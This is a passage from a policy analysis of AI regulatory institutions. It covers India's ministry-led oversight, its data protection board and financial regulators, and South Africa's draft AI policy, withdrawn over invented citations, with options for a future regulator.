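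The Chamber has moved faster on large technology companies' market power than on AI. On 3 December 2026 it passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which now goes to the Senate (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*). The bill could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special rules (The Rio Times, *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill*, 2026). Two days before the vote, *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) noted that American trade pressure was growing. The Chamber passed the bill despite that pressure, so the pressure alone can't explain why the AI bills are stuck.

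The digital markets bill would create a new unit inside Cade, Brazil's competition authority. The unit would investigate companies, but Cade's tribunal, whose members serve fixed terms, would decide which special duties to impose. Deputies rejected an amendment that would have given Congress the final say over which companies come under the rules. Lula's government also proposed this bill, and was evidently willing to leave decisions about some of the world's most powerful companies to an existing tribunal.

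## India's reliance on ministries and existing regulators

Brazil's president wants to put a council of ministers above the country's AI regulator. India already has a similar council, but no AI regulator beneath it. The Reserve Bank of India oversees banks that use AI, the securities regulator oversees stockbrokers, and the IT ministry writes rules for social networks. India has no default regulator for other uses, such as hiring software. The government defended this arrangement in parliament in December 2025. Ten months later, the responsible minister said that AI's risks now warranted a law.

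### Why India declined an AI law

The IT ministry published its guidelines on AI on 5 November 2025, after receiving more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, argued that existing laws could deal with many of the risks. For example, the criminal code already covers using a deepfake to impersonate someone. They thought India should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology, and that its main aim for now should be growth. They wanted regulators to avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary, and companies to adopt voluntary standards, some of which could become compulsory later.

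The committee did find gaps in existing laws. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents would abort girls, and software that reads medical scans might help people get around the ban. The committee wanted the government to close such gaps by amending individual laws.

Ravindran and colleagues also acknowledged that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI the government buys. This weakens the argument for relying on existing expertise, although a new regulator would have to recruit from the same pool.

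### The group that left out the regulators

The guidelines proposed a small, permanent group to coordinate policy. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), a two-page memorandum dated 13 April, created a rather different one:

| | Proposed in November 2025 | Created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | The government's principal scientific adviser | The IT minister |
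| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, banking, securities and others | None |
| Other members | Five ministries and departments, including home and foreign affairs, and a government think tank | The junior IT minister, senior officials and advisers, and a national security representative |
| Added tasks | | Planning for job losses, and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" |

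The group can issue guidelines on how to hold companies to existing law, but the memorandum gives it no budget or power to impose fines. The memorandum has no basis in statute and was approved by the minister who chairs the group, so a successor could presumably replace it with a new one.

Leaving the regulators out of the group has one possible advantage, since a central bank official has less reason to defer to a minister when not serving on a committee under him. But the group is supposed to coordinate the regulators' work on AI, which will be hard to do well if they aren't members.

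The ministry set up the Technology and Policy Expert Committee a few days later to advise the group. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that the committee's members include academics and representatives of three technology industry bodies. The IT ministry's top civil servant chairs the committee and also convenes the group, so the outside members' advice reaches the minister through his own department.

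The AI Safety Institute is meant to test systems, draft standards and advise regulators. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build the country's AI industry, and has no statute or enforcement powers. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set aside about 205 million of the 104 billion rupees, or 0.2 percent, for "safe and trusted AI".

### How binding rules appear anyway

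India can impose duties on AI companies without an AI law because older statutes let ministries and regulators write detailed rules. The Information Technology Act of 2000 protects platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms follow conditions set by the government. The IT ministry can create new duties by changing those conditions.

India's IT ministry has issued rules on synthetic content, meaning realistic images, video and audio made or altered by AI. It published a draft in October 2025, and the final version took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms must label such content, and the largest must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and check the answers. The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful material after an official order.

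The rules went from draft to enforcement very quickly, in four months. But the government both writes them and issues many of the removal orders. A platform has three hours to decide whether a deepfake that embarrasses a minister is fraud or satire, and it will usually find it safer to delete the video. By April the ministry was proposing stricter labels that would stay visible throughout a video. Nadkarni reports that press groups demanded the withdrawal of the draft amendments, while a digital rights group warned of censorship on an unprecedented scale. It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the proposal.

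Courts provide the main check on such rules. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down an earlier rule that would have let a government unit identify false news about the government's own work. Companies can also push back. In March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indians, then dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. The quick reversal showed flexibility, but a company that had delayed a product to comply would have gained nothing.

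### The financial regulators

In August 2025, a Reserve Bank committee on AI in finance recommended that banks' boards approve an AI policy, that banks report AI failures, and that supervisors tolerate a first mistake. Its report has so far had its clearest effect outside finance, because Ravindran and colleagues adapted its seven principles for the whole economy. The report itself was not binding, but the Reserve Bank could turn the recommendations into directions that every bank must obey. In 2024 it had published draft rules on testing the models that lenders use to make credit decisions. It is unclear whether the Reserve Bank has made the recommendations or the draft rules binding.

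The securities regulator, SEBI, moved sooner. Since February 2025 its regulations have made financial firms responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, even one bought from a vendor. That June it proposed more detailed guidelines on testing, human oversight, bias and telling clients when AI is involved. Again, it is unclear whether final guidelines followed. Even without them, the February regulations are useful because they stop a broker from blaming its supplier and let SEBI hold a company it already licenses responsible.

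Neither regulator is as well protected as Brazil's agencies are on paper. The central government appoints the Reserve Bank's governor for up to five years, can remove him, and can legally give the bank directions in the public interest. In December 2018 the governor, Urjit Patel, resigned after months of conflict with the government, although he cited personal reasons. The bank's outside directors are no more secure. Business Standard's *Govt reappoints Anand Mahindra to RBI Board; Somanath Panicker joins* (2026) reports that the government appointed two of them in August for four years "or until further orders". One of them, Anand Mahindra, chairs a business group that includes a large lender the bank supervises.

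But both regulators have money and powers that a ministry committee lacks:

| Body | Legal basis | Money | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank | Act of 1934 | Its own income | Issue binding directions, inspect and fine lenders |
| SEBI | Act of 1992 | Mostly fees from the industry | Make regulations, investigate and fine |
| Data Protection Board | Act of 2023 | IT ministry's budget | Issue orders and fines, but not rules |
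| AI Governance and Economic Group | Ministry memorandum | None specified | Coordinate and issue guidelines |
| Expert committee | Ministry decision | None specified | Advise |
| AI Safety Institute | Government programme | IndiaAI Mission | Test, research and draft standards |

A finance minister who is angry with the Reserve Bank can't stop its inspections by freezing its funding, as Brazil's government did to Aneel, because the bank earns far more than it spends and pays the surplus to the government. The IT minister has more control over his committees, which depend on him even to meet.

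Committees can also stop producing work. A separate government committee on AI and copyright finished its first paper in December 2025 and promised a second within two months. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee still hadn't prepared the second paper.

### A Data Protection Board without members

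The Data Protection Board, which is supposed to enforce the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, looks most like a general regulator. The government formally established it on 13 November 2025, but a year later had not appointed anyone to it.

*FAQs on Data Protection Board*, by DSCI, one of the industry bodies on the expert committee, explains how the Board should work. One selection committee recommends a chair to the government, and another recommends the other members. Civil servants, including the IT ministry's top official, hold three of the five seats on the committee that recommends the chair. The same official leads the other committee, where civil servants hold two of the four seats. Members serve two-year terms, which the government can renew.

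The recruitment terms favour people near the end of their careers, as the telecoms regulator's rules long did. MeitY's *Appointment to the post of Chairperson and other Members* (2026) sets a minimum age of 55 and requires members to leave at 65. Candidates must have held a senior post in government, a research institution or a fairly large company. For a year after leaving, members can't take any job without the government's approval. This slows moves to companies, but it also lets the government decide whether former members can work during that year.

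The Data Protection Board gets its money through the IT ministry and needs government approval to hire staff, some of whom will probably be officials on secondment. According to *DPDP Rules 2025 + Data Protection Board* (2025), it has a budget of 100 million rupees for 2026–27, a twentieth of what the telecoms regulator spends. The advertised salaries for a chair and four members would take almost a quarter of this, leaving about 75 million rupees to oversee data protection for 1.4 billion people.

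The Board can fine a company up to 2.5 billion rupees for poor data security, and the money goes to the treasury. Companies can appeal to the telecoms tribunal. But the Board can't write rules. If it found that lenders kept making the same mistake, it would have to punish them one by one or ask the ministry to change the rules. The government can also ask the Board to reconsider its orders.

The act is more lenient toward the state than toward companies. The government can exempt any public body from the act on grounds such as security or public order. Departments can also use people's data to run benefits without asking for fresh consent, and the act's rights to see and correct data mostly depend on consent. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear challenges to the act but didn't suspend it. One of the challenges is to a clause that makes it harder for citizens to get information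 about officials.

The ministry advertised the Board's posts on 6 May 2026 and gave candidates 30 days to apply. An official told the Hindustan Times that the government had not settled the appointments by 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). Companies had been able to apply to the Board since 13 November to register as consent managers, which help people control who uses their data. Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was ready, even if the companies were.

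Most of the act's duties don't start until May 2027 under the government's timetable, so the delay has done less harm than it might have, but it has still done some. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, points to a growing number of court rulings that send people to the Board with their complaints.

### A refused loan and a lost ration card

Suppose a tailor in Hyderabad applies to a private bank for a 200,000-rupee loan to buy sewing machines. She has never missed a payment, but the bank's software rejects her application because people in her mostly Muslim neighbourhood have repaid fewer loans.

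The Reserve Bank's rules forbid lenders to discriminate by religion, caste or sex, and require them to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. The tailor's letter might mention only a low internal score. She can complain to the bank and then to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, but the ombudsman doesn't normally review a lender's commercial judgement. The Reserve Bank's supervisors have much more power. They can demand the bank's records, compare its refusals across neighbourhoods and order it to change the software for everyone, but it is hard for her to get them to investigate.

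From 2027 the Data Protection Board could punish the bank for using inaccurate data about her, but that wouldn't help because the data correctly records where she lives. The discrimination comes from what the software infers from her neighbourhood.

Telangana's state data-matching system, Samagra Vedika, confused a rickshaw puller with a car owner who had a similar name, and his family lost its subsidised food rations.

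The state food department could restore the card, but it would be judging its own system. A district grievance officer and a state food commission also hear complaints about rations. The state government appoints both, and neither clearly has the power to make the department test or change its software. India's national auditor is independent and could examine the system, but it can only report what it finds. The Reserve Bank has no authority over food rations, and the minister's AI group doesn't hear complaints.

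The Data Protection Board would be more useful to the mother than to her daughter, because the department did use the wrong data in the mother's case. From 2027, the department will have a duty to keep data accurate when using it to make decisions about people. The Board depends on the central government rather than Telangana's, so it might be fairly bold in dealing with a state department. If a central ministry ran the system, the Board would be investigating the government that appoints its members and approves its staff.

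That leaves the courts as the only independent bodies that could order the state to put things right. In April 2022 the Supreme Court told Telangana to carry out in-person checks on the roughly 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled. The order was powerful, but by then the families had gone without food subsidies, and most people in the mother's position can't afford to sue. Indian courts have acted much faster for film stars. In April 2026 the Delhi High Court barred people from using AI to exploit the actor Allu Arjun's face and voice, without first hearing the other side.

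### Speed when the minister wants it

The government's strongest argument is that it can act while other countries are still designing institutions. Its labelling rules took four months, whereas the EU postponed its rules on credit and hiring software by 16 months. Existing regulators also already have inspectors, licences and legal powers. A new AI authority would probably need years to learn as much about banks as the Reserve Bank knows.

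Relying on ministries and existing regulators works well for the tailor's bank but badly for her mother's ration card, because no independent body already regulates how government departments use AI. It also works only when the people in charge want to act. The ministry finished the labelling rules in four months, but it had spent more than six months trying to fill five posts on a Board that might investigate the ministry.

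The IT ministry also has a stake in the industry's success. The guidelines make it responsible for the "adoption and regulation of AI systems". By August 2025 its programme was offering companies and researchers subsidised access to more than 38,000 specialised chips. It had also chosen four start-ups to build Indian models, and the state was to receive shares in return for 60 percent of the support it gave them. The state would then own part of the companies whose models its safety institute is supposed to test, much as South Africa's government part-owned the phone company that its telecoms regulator oversaw. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is also the railways minister, so he could end up chairing discussions of AI that the railways use.

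A ministry can sensibly promote AI, and may learn things by doing so that a distant regulator would miss. But if it does, another body should investigate harm caused by a state-backed model or a government department.

The government may yet create such a body. In December 2025 it told parliament that India didn't yet need a single law across all industries. By July 2026 the ministry's top official was saying that it might (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, though he still wanted industry to take main responsibility for managing risks (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 23 October he said the risks now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026), but he didn't say who would enforce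 it.

The consultation paper was still unpublished in early December. The ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). New models will keep arriving, but the gap in the ration case doesn't depend on them, since Telangana's system only had to match names. A short law could close that gap by letting an independent body inspect any automated system a department uses to refuse benefits, and order the department to restore payments during the inspection. The Reserve Bank could keep supervising lenders as it does now.

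## South Africa's withdrawn plan for new AI bodies

South Africa's plans got further than India's. Its government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, then withdrew it 16 days later because some of the academic sources in its reference list didn't exist. As of early December 2026, South Africa has no AI law or AI regulator, and the government hasn't published a new draft.

### Seven new bodies

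The 86-page *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, 2026) proposed seven bodies:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or Office | Coordinate policy and track progress |
| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit systems and certify them |
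| AI Ombudsperson | Let people challenge automated decisions and get redress |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate people when it is unclear who is liable |
| National AI Safety Institute | Research safety and write guidelines |
| Monitoring centre | Watch how well public services perform |

The draft left out most of what would make these bodies independent. It had no rules on who would appoint or dismiss their leaders, how long the leaders would serve or how the bodies would hire staff. The Commission and the Ethics Board could each be a public entity "under government influence" or a more independent non-profit company, depending on its relationship with the communications ministry. The draft suggested no legal form for the Regulatory Authority and mentioned no fines.

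The draft was just as vague about funding. It modelled the superfund on the Road Accident Fund, which is funded by a fuel levy and has been in financial trouble for years, but didn't say who would fund the AI version. Under the draft's timetable, the government would start designing the institutions and finding money for them in 2026/27, the same year that rules for high-risk uses were supposed to take effect. The first year's tasks, which included finishing the policy, were scheduled for a financial year that had ended ten days before the draft came out.

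The department called the draft a "work-in-progress" and said it had kept the wording open so that experts could help fill it in. That approach is reasonable for deciding what counts as high-risk but worse for setting appointment rules, because ministers and companies have the most to gain when those rules are loose.

The draft took the idea of risk categories from the EU AI Act. It also proposed that large platforms assess their own risks and undergo independent audits, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires. But it gave only scattered examples of high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, policing and healthcare, rather than a list.

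### One regulator or several?

In February 2026 the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that the government had chosen a "multi-regulator model rather than a single AI regulator". The April draft proposed both a multi-regulator model and a new Authority that would audit and certify systems in every sector. ICASA would oversee AI in telecoms and broadcasting, the Information Regulator would handle personal data, and the competition and financial authorities would keep their own fields. A forum run by the communications ministry would coordinate these regulators. Baker McKenzie was right about the existing regulators, but it is unclear whether the government added the new bodies later or the firm's summary left them out.

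The two models didn't fit together well. Suppose a bank's loan software rejects too many black applicants. The Ethics Board would be responsible for bias, the Authority would audit for fairness, and the Human Rights Commission would "address biases in AI systems". A separate "independent oversight body" would certify high-stakes systems, and the Information Regulator and the financial authorities would also have roles. The draft didn't explain whose finding would prevail. The forum also didn't include the National Credit Regulator, which enforces the existing ban on discriminatory lending.

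The ministry would run the forum, "oversee AI regulatory compliance" and promote AI through partnerships with companies. India's IT ministry has the same conflict of interest.

### What the invented references show

The news site News24 discovered that several of the academic journals in the draft's reference list were fictitious. According to ITWeb, as many as six of the 67 references were invented. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of invented academic sources at 10 percent or more. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026).

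The formal withdrawal took longer. The Cabinet's approval became public on 5 June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and the notice appeared in the official gazette on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for comments. The department suspended two officials as a precaution while it investigated. ITWeb reported that members of parliament worried the two might be scapegoats for poor oversight higher up. The outcome of the investigation is unclear.

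According to ITWeb, all five of the government's groups of ministries had agreed to send the draft to the Cabinet. Malatsi later said, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", a quote used as the headline of an interview-based report by Whitehead (2026). The ANC's study group on communications (2026) blamed Malatsi, who belongs to the Democratic Alliance, the ANC's coalition partner and rival. But ANC ministers sat in the Cabinet that approved the draft.

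This is fair evidence that the department that wanted to coordinate AI regulation checked its work poorly. The draft also calls its main regulator an "Authority" in one section and a "Council" in the next, and the entry on the Commission discusses "the Board", apparently because someone copied it from the entry on the Ethics Board. But this is one document from one department, and a new regulator might have quite different staff.

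The draft's sections on the new bodies cite no evidence, real or invented. This is a more serious fault than the fake journals, but it attracted much less attention. Of the draft's 24 footnotes, 22 support definitions of AI, machine learning and deep learning, so the invented references are a poor guide to whether the policy was good. Replacing them with real ones would not have strengthened the case for an AI Regulatory Authority.

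### A redraft that nobody outside can read

In May the department announced a panel of seven outside experts (ITWeb counted six) to review the draft, recommend changes and replace the bad citations. Department staff would help with the drafting. TechCentral reported a plan to send a new version to the Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027.

That timetable has slipped. Van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported in late October that the new draft was due before the Cabinet by March 2027. It is unclear whether the team met its November deadline. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*, reported that the text will stay secret until the Cabinet approves it for public comment.

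Parliament hasn't learned much more about the rewrite than the public has. On 24 November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting the policy had told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. Journalists needed about two weeks to find a fault that the whole government had missed, so keeping the new version from outsiders for longer than necessary seems unwise. Publishing the panel's working draft and its reference list would cost almost nothing.

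### Who can act now

Several bodies already have powers that cover some uses of AI:

| Body | What it can do about AI | Who chooses its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Information Regulator | Order companies and public bodies to stop misusing personal data | National Assembly recommends, president appoints |
| National Credit Regulator | Take lenders that discriminate to a tribunal | Trade minister |
| Financial Sector Conduct Authority | Punish financial firms that treat customers unfairly | Finance minister |
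| Reserve Bank | Make banks control the risks of faulty models | President |
| Competition Commission | Investigate price-fixing and abuse of market power | Trade minister |

The financial authorities are the best placed of these. They license the companies they oversee, and the constitution protects the Reserve Bank's independence. In a joint report in November 2025, the Reserve Bank's supervisors and the conduct authority found that about half of banks were using AI. The Competition Commission has shown that it can win concessions from foreign technology companies. After its inquiry into digital platforms and the news media, which ended the same month, Google agreed to a support package for South African media worth R688 million. But regulating market power is different from regulating biased hiring systems, and no sector regulator covers hiring.

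People can also go to an equality court, which hears discrimination claims against companies and the state. They don't need a lawyer, and once they have shown a plausible case, the other side has to disprove it. But a rejected applicant rarely knows how the software treated other applicants.

South Africa's social security agency automatically checks applicants for a R370 monthly grant against their bank accounts and government databases. A woman whose cousin sent her R700 for school shoes could lose the grant, because the check treated the deposit as income and the limit was R624. Campaign groups had to go to court because no regulator had stopped the practice. In January 2025 the High Court found the system unconstitutional in several respects, and the government sought to appeal.

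### What the Information Regulator can do

The Information Regulator enforces the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). Section 71 restricts decisions that seriously affect someone and rest solely on automated profiling, including profiling of creditworthiness or performance at work. A bank may still let software decide on loans if it tells applicants enough about the logic and gives them a chance to respond.

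This right is narrower than it looks. If a clerk glances at each result and clicks "confirm", the bank can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. An applicant may get an explanation, but the bank has no duty to test whether its software rejects one racial group more than another. The penalties are also weak. Breaking section 71 isn't an offence in itself, so the Regulator must order the bank to comply and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is R10 million, or 0.01 percent of revenue for a bank that takes in R100 billion.

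The Regulator's formal independence is fairly good. A multiparty committee of the National Assembly nominates its chair and four other members, and a majority of the whole Assembly must approve them before the president appoints them. No party has held a majority since the 2024 election. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years, and only the Assembly can have them removed, for misconduct, incapacity or incompetence. The chair, Pansy Tlakula, began her second five-year term in December 2021, so it should have just ended, but it is unclear who has succeeded her.

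The Regulator's funding is less secure, because Parliament votes its budget each year through the justice department. In recent years the Regulator has had roughly R100 million and about 100 staff to oversee data protection and access to information nationwide.

Even so, in July 2023 the Regulator issued its first fine, of R5 million, to the justice department itself, which had failed to obey an order to fix its security. The fine is better evidence of independence than anything in the statute, although fining a department only moves public money from one part of the state to another. In December 2024 the Regulator also fined the basic education department R5 million, in a dispute over publishing school-leavers' exam results in newspapers, but the High Court sided with the department a year later. Both cases involved ordinary data protection, and it is unclear whether the Regulator has ever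 penalised anyone over an automated decision.

### Three ways forward

South Africa could create a new authority, strengthen the Information Regulator or coordinate the bodies it already has. The cost comparison uses invented staff numbers and an assumed cost of R1.1 million a year per specialist, roughly ICASA's average cost per employee.

| | New authority | Stronger Information Regulator | Coordination |
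|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay per year | R110 million for 100 staff | R44 million for 40 staff | R7 million for a secretariat of six |
| New law | Needed for everything | Needed for wider powers | Not needed to begin |
| Possible start | Mid-2030s, at POPIA's pace | 2027 for guidance, later for new powers | 2027 |
| Main route for capture | Ministers who choose its leaders; large AI companies | Justice department's hold on its budget | Each industry's ties to its regulator; the ministry running the forum |

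According to the draft, South Africa lacks institutions suited to risks such as algorithmic bias. In November, the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. A single new authority could pool scarce engineers and cover hiring software, and people would know where to complain. But it would take a long time to set up. The president signed the data protection law in November 2013, the Information Regulator's first members took office in December 2016, and its main enforcement powers took effect only in July 2021. If Parliament passed an AI law in 2028 and the government moved at the same speed, the authority would start enforcing it around 2035.

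A new authority's independence would also depend on its statute. During state capture, the president could damage the tax agency by controlling one appointment, and the draft had no appointment rules to prevent a repeat. ICASA would be a better model for those rules than NERSA, because ministers need the National Assembly's approval to appoint ICASA's members but can choose NERSA's alone.

**A stronger Information Regulator.** The case for this option is much the same as for Brazil's ANPD, since the institution already exists and has powers over public bodies as well as companies. Unlike ANPD, it has never been part of the presidency, and it has fined the department that handles its budget. The draft described section 71 as a useful tool. The main objection, as with ANPD, is that some AI systems use no personal data. Privacy lawyers also may not know how to test a model. The Regulator is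 small and busy, and 40 good specialists would be hard to find at public-sector pay.

**Coordination.** Baker McKenzie described this approach in February as the government's choice. Supporters can argue, as India's government does, that existing regulators already know their industries. It is also the quickest option, because regulators can sign agreements and share test results without a new law. But the low cost in the table is misleading. If five regulators each hired eight specialists, they would spend R44 million a year, as much as the stronger Information Regulator would cost. If they hired nobody, the forum would mostly be a series of meetings. Software used for hiring and many government systems would still have no regulator, and the ministry would set the forum's agenda.

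Strengthening the Information Regulator, while leaving AI in banks and insurers to the financial authorities, looks like the best of the three options. The regulator could begin in 2027 by publishing guidance on what "solely" automated means and by inspecting one large government system, such as the grant checks. Parliament would then need to give it power over AI that uses no personal data, let it fine organisations for a first serious breach, and approve its budget separately from the justice department's. None of this has to wait for the Cabinet to approve a new draft in March.
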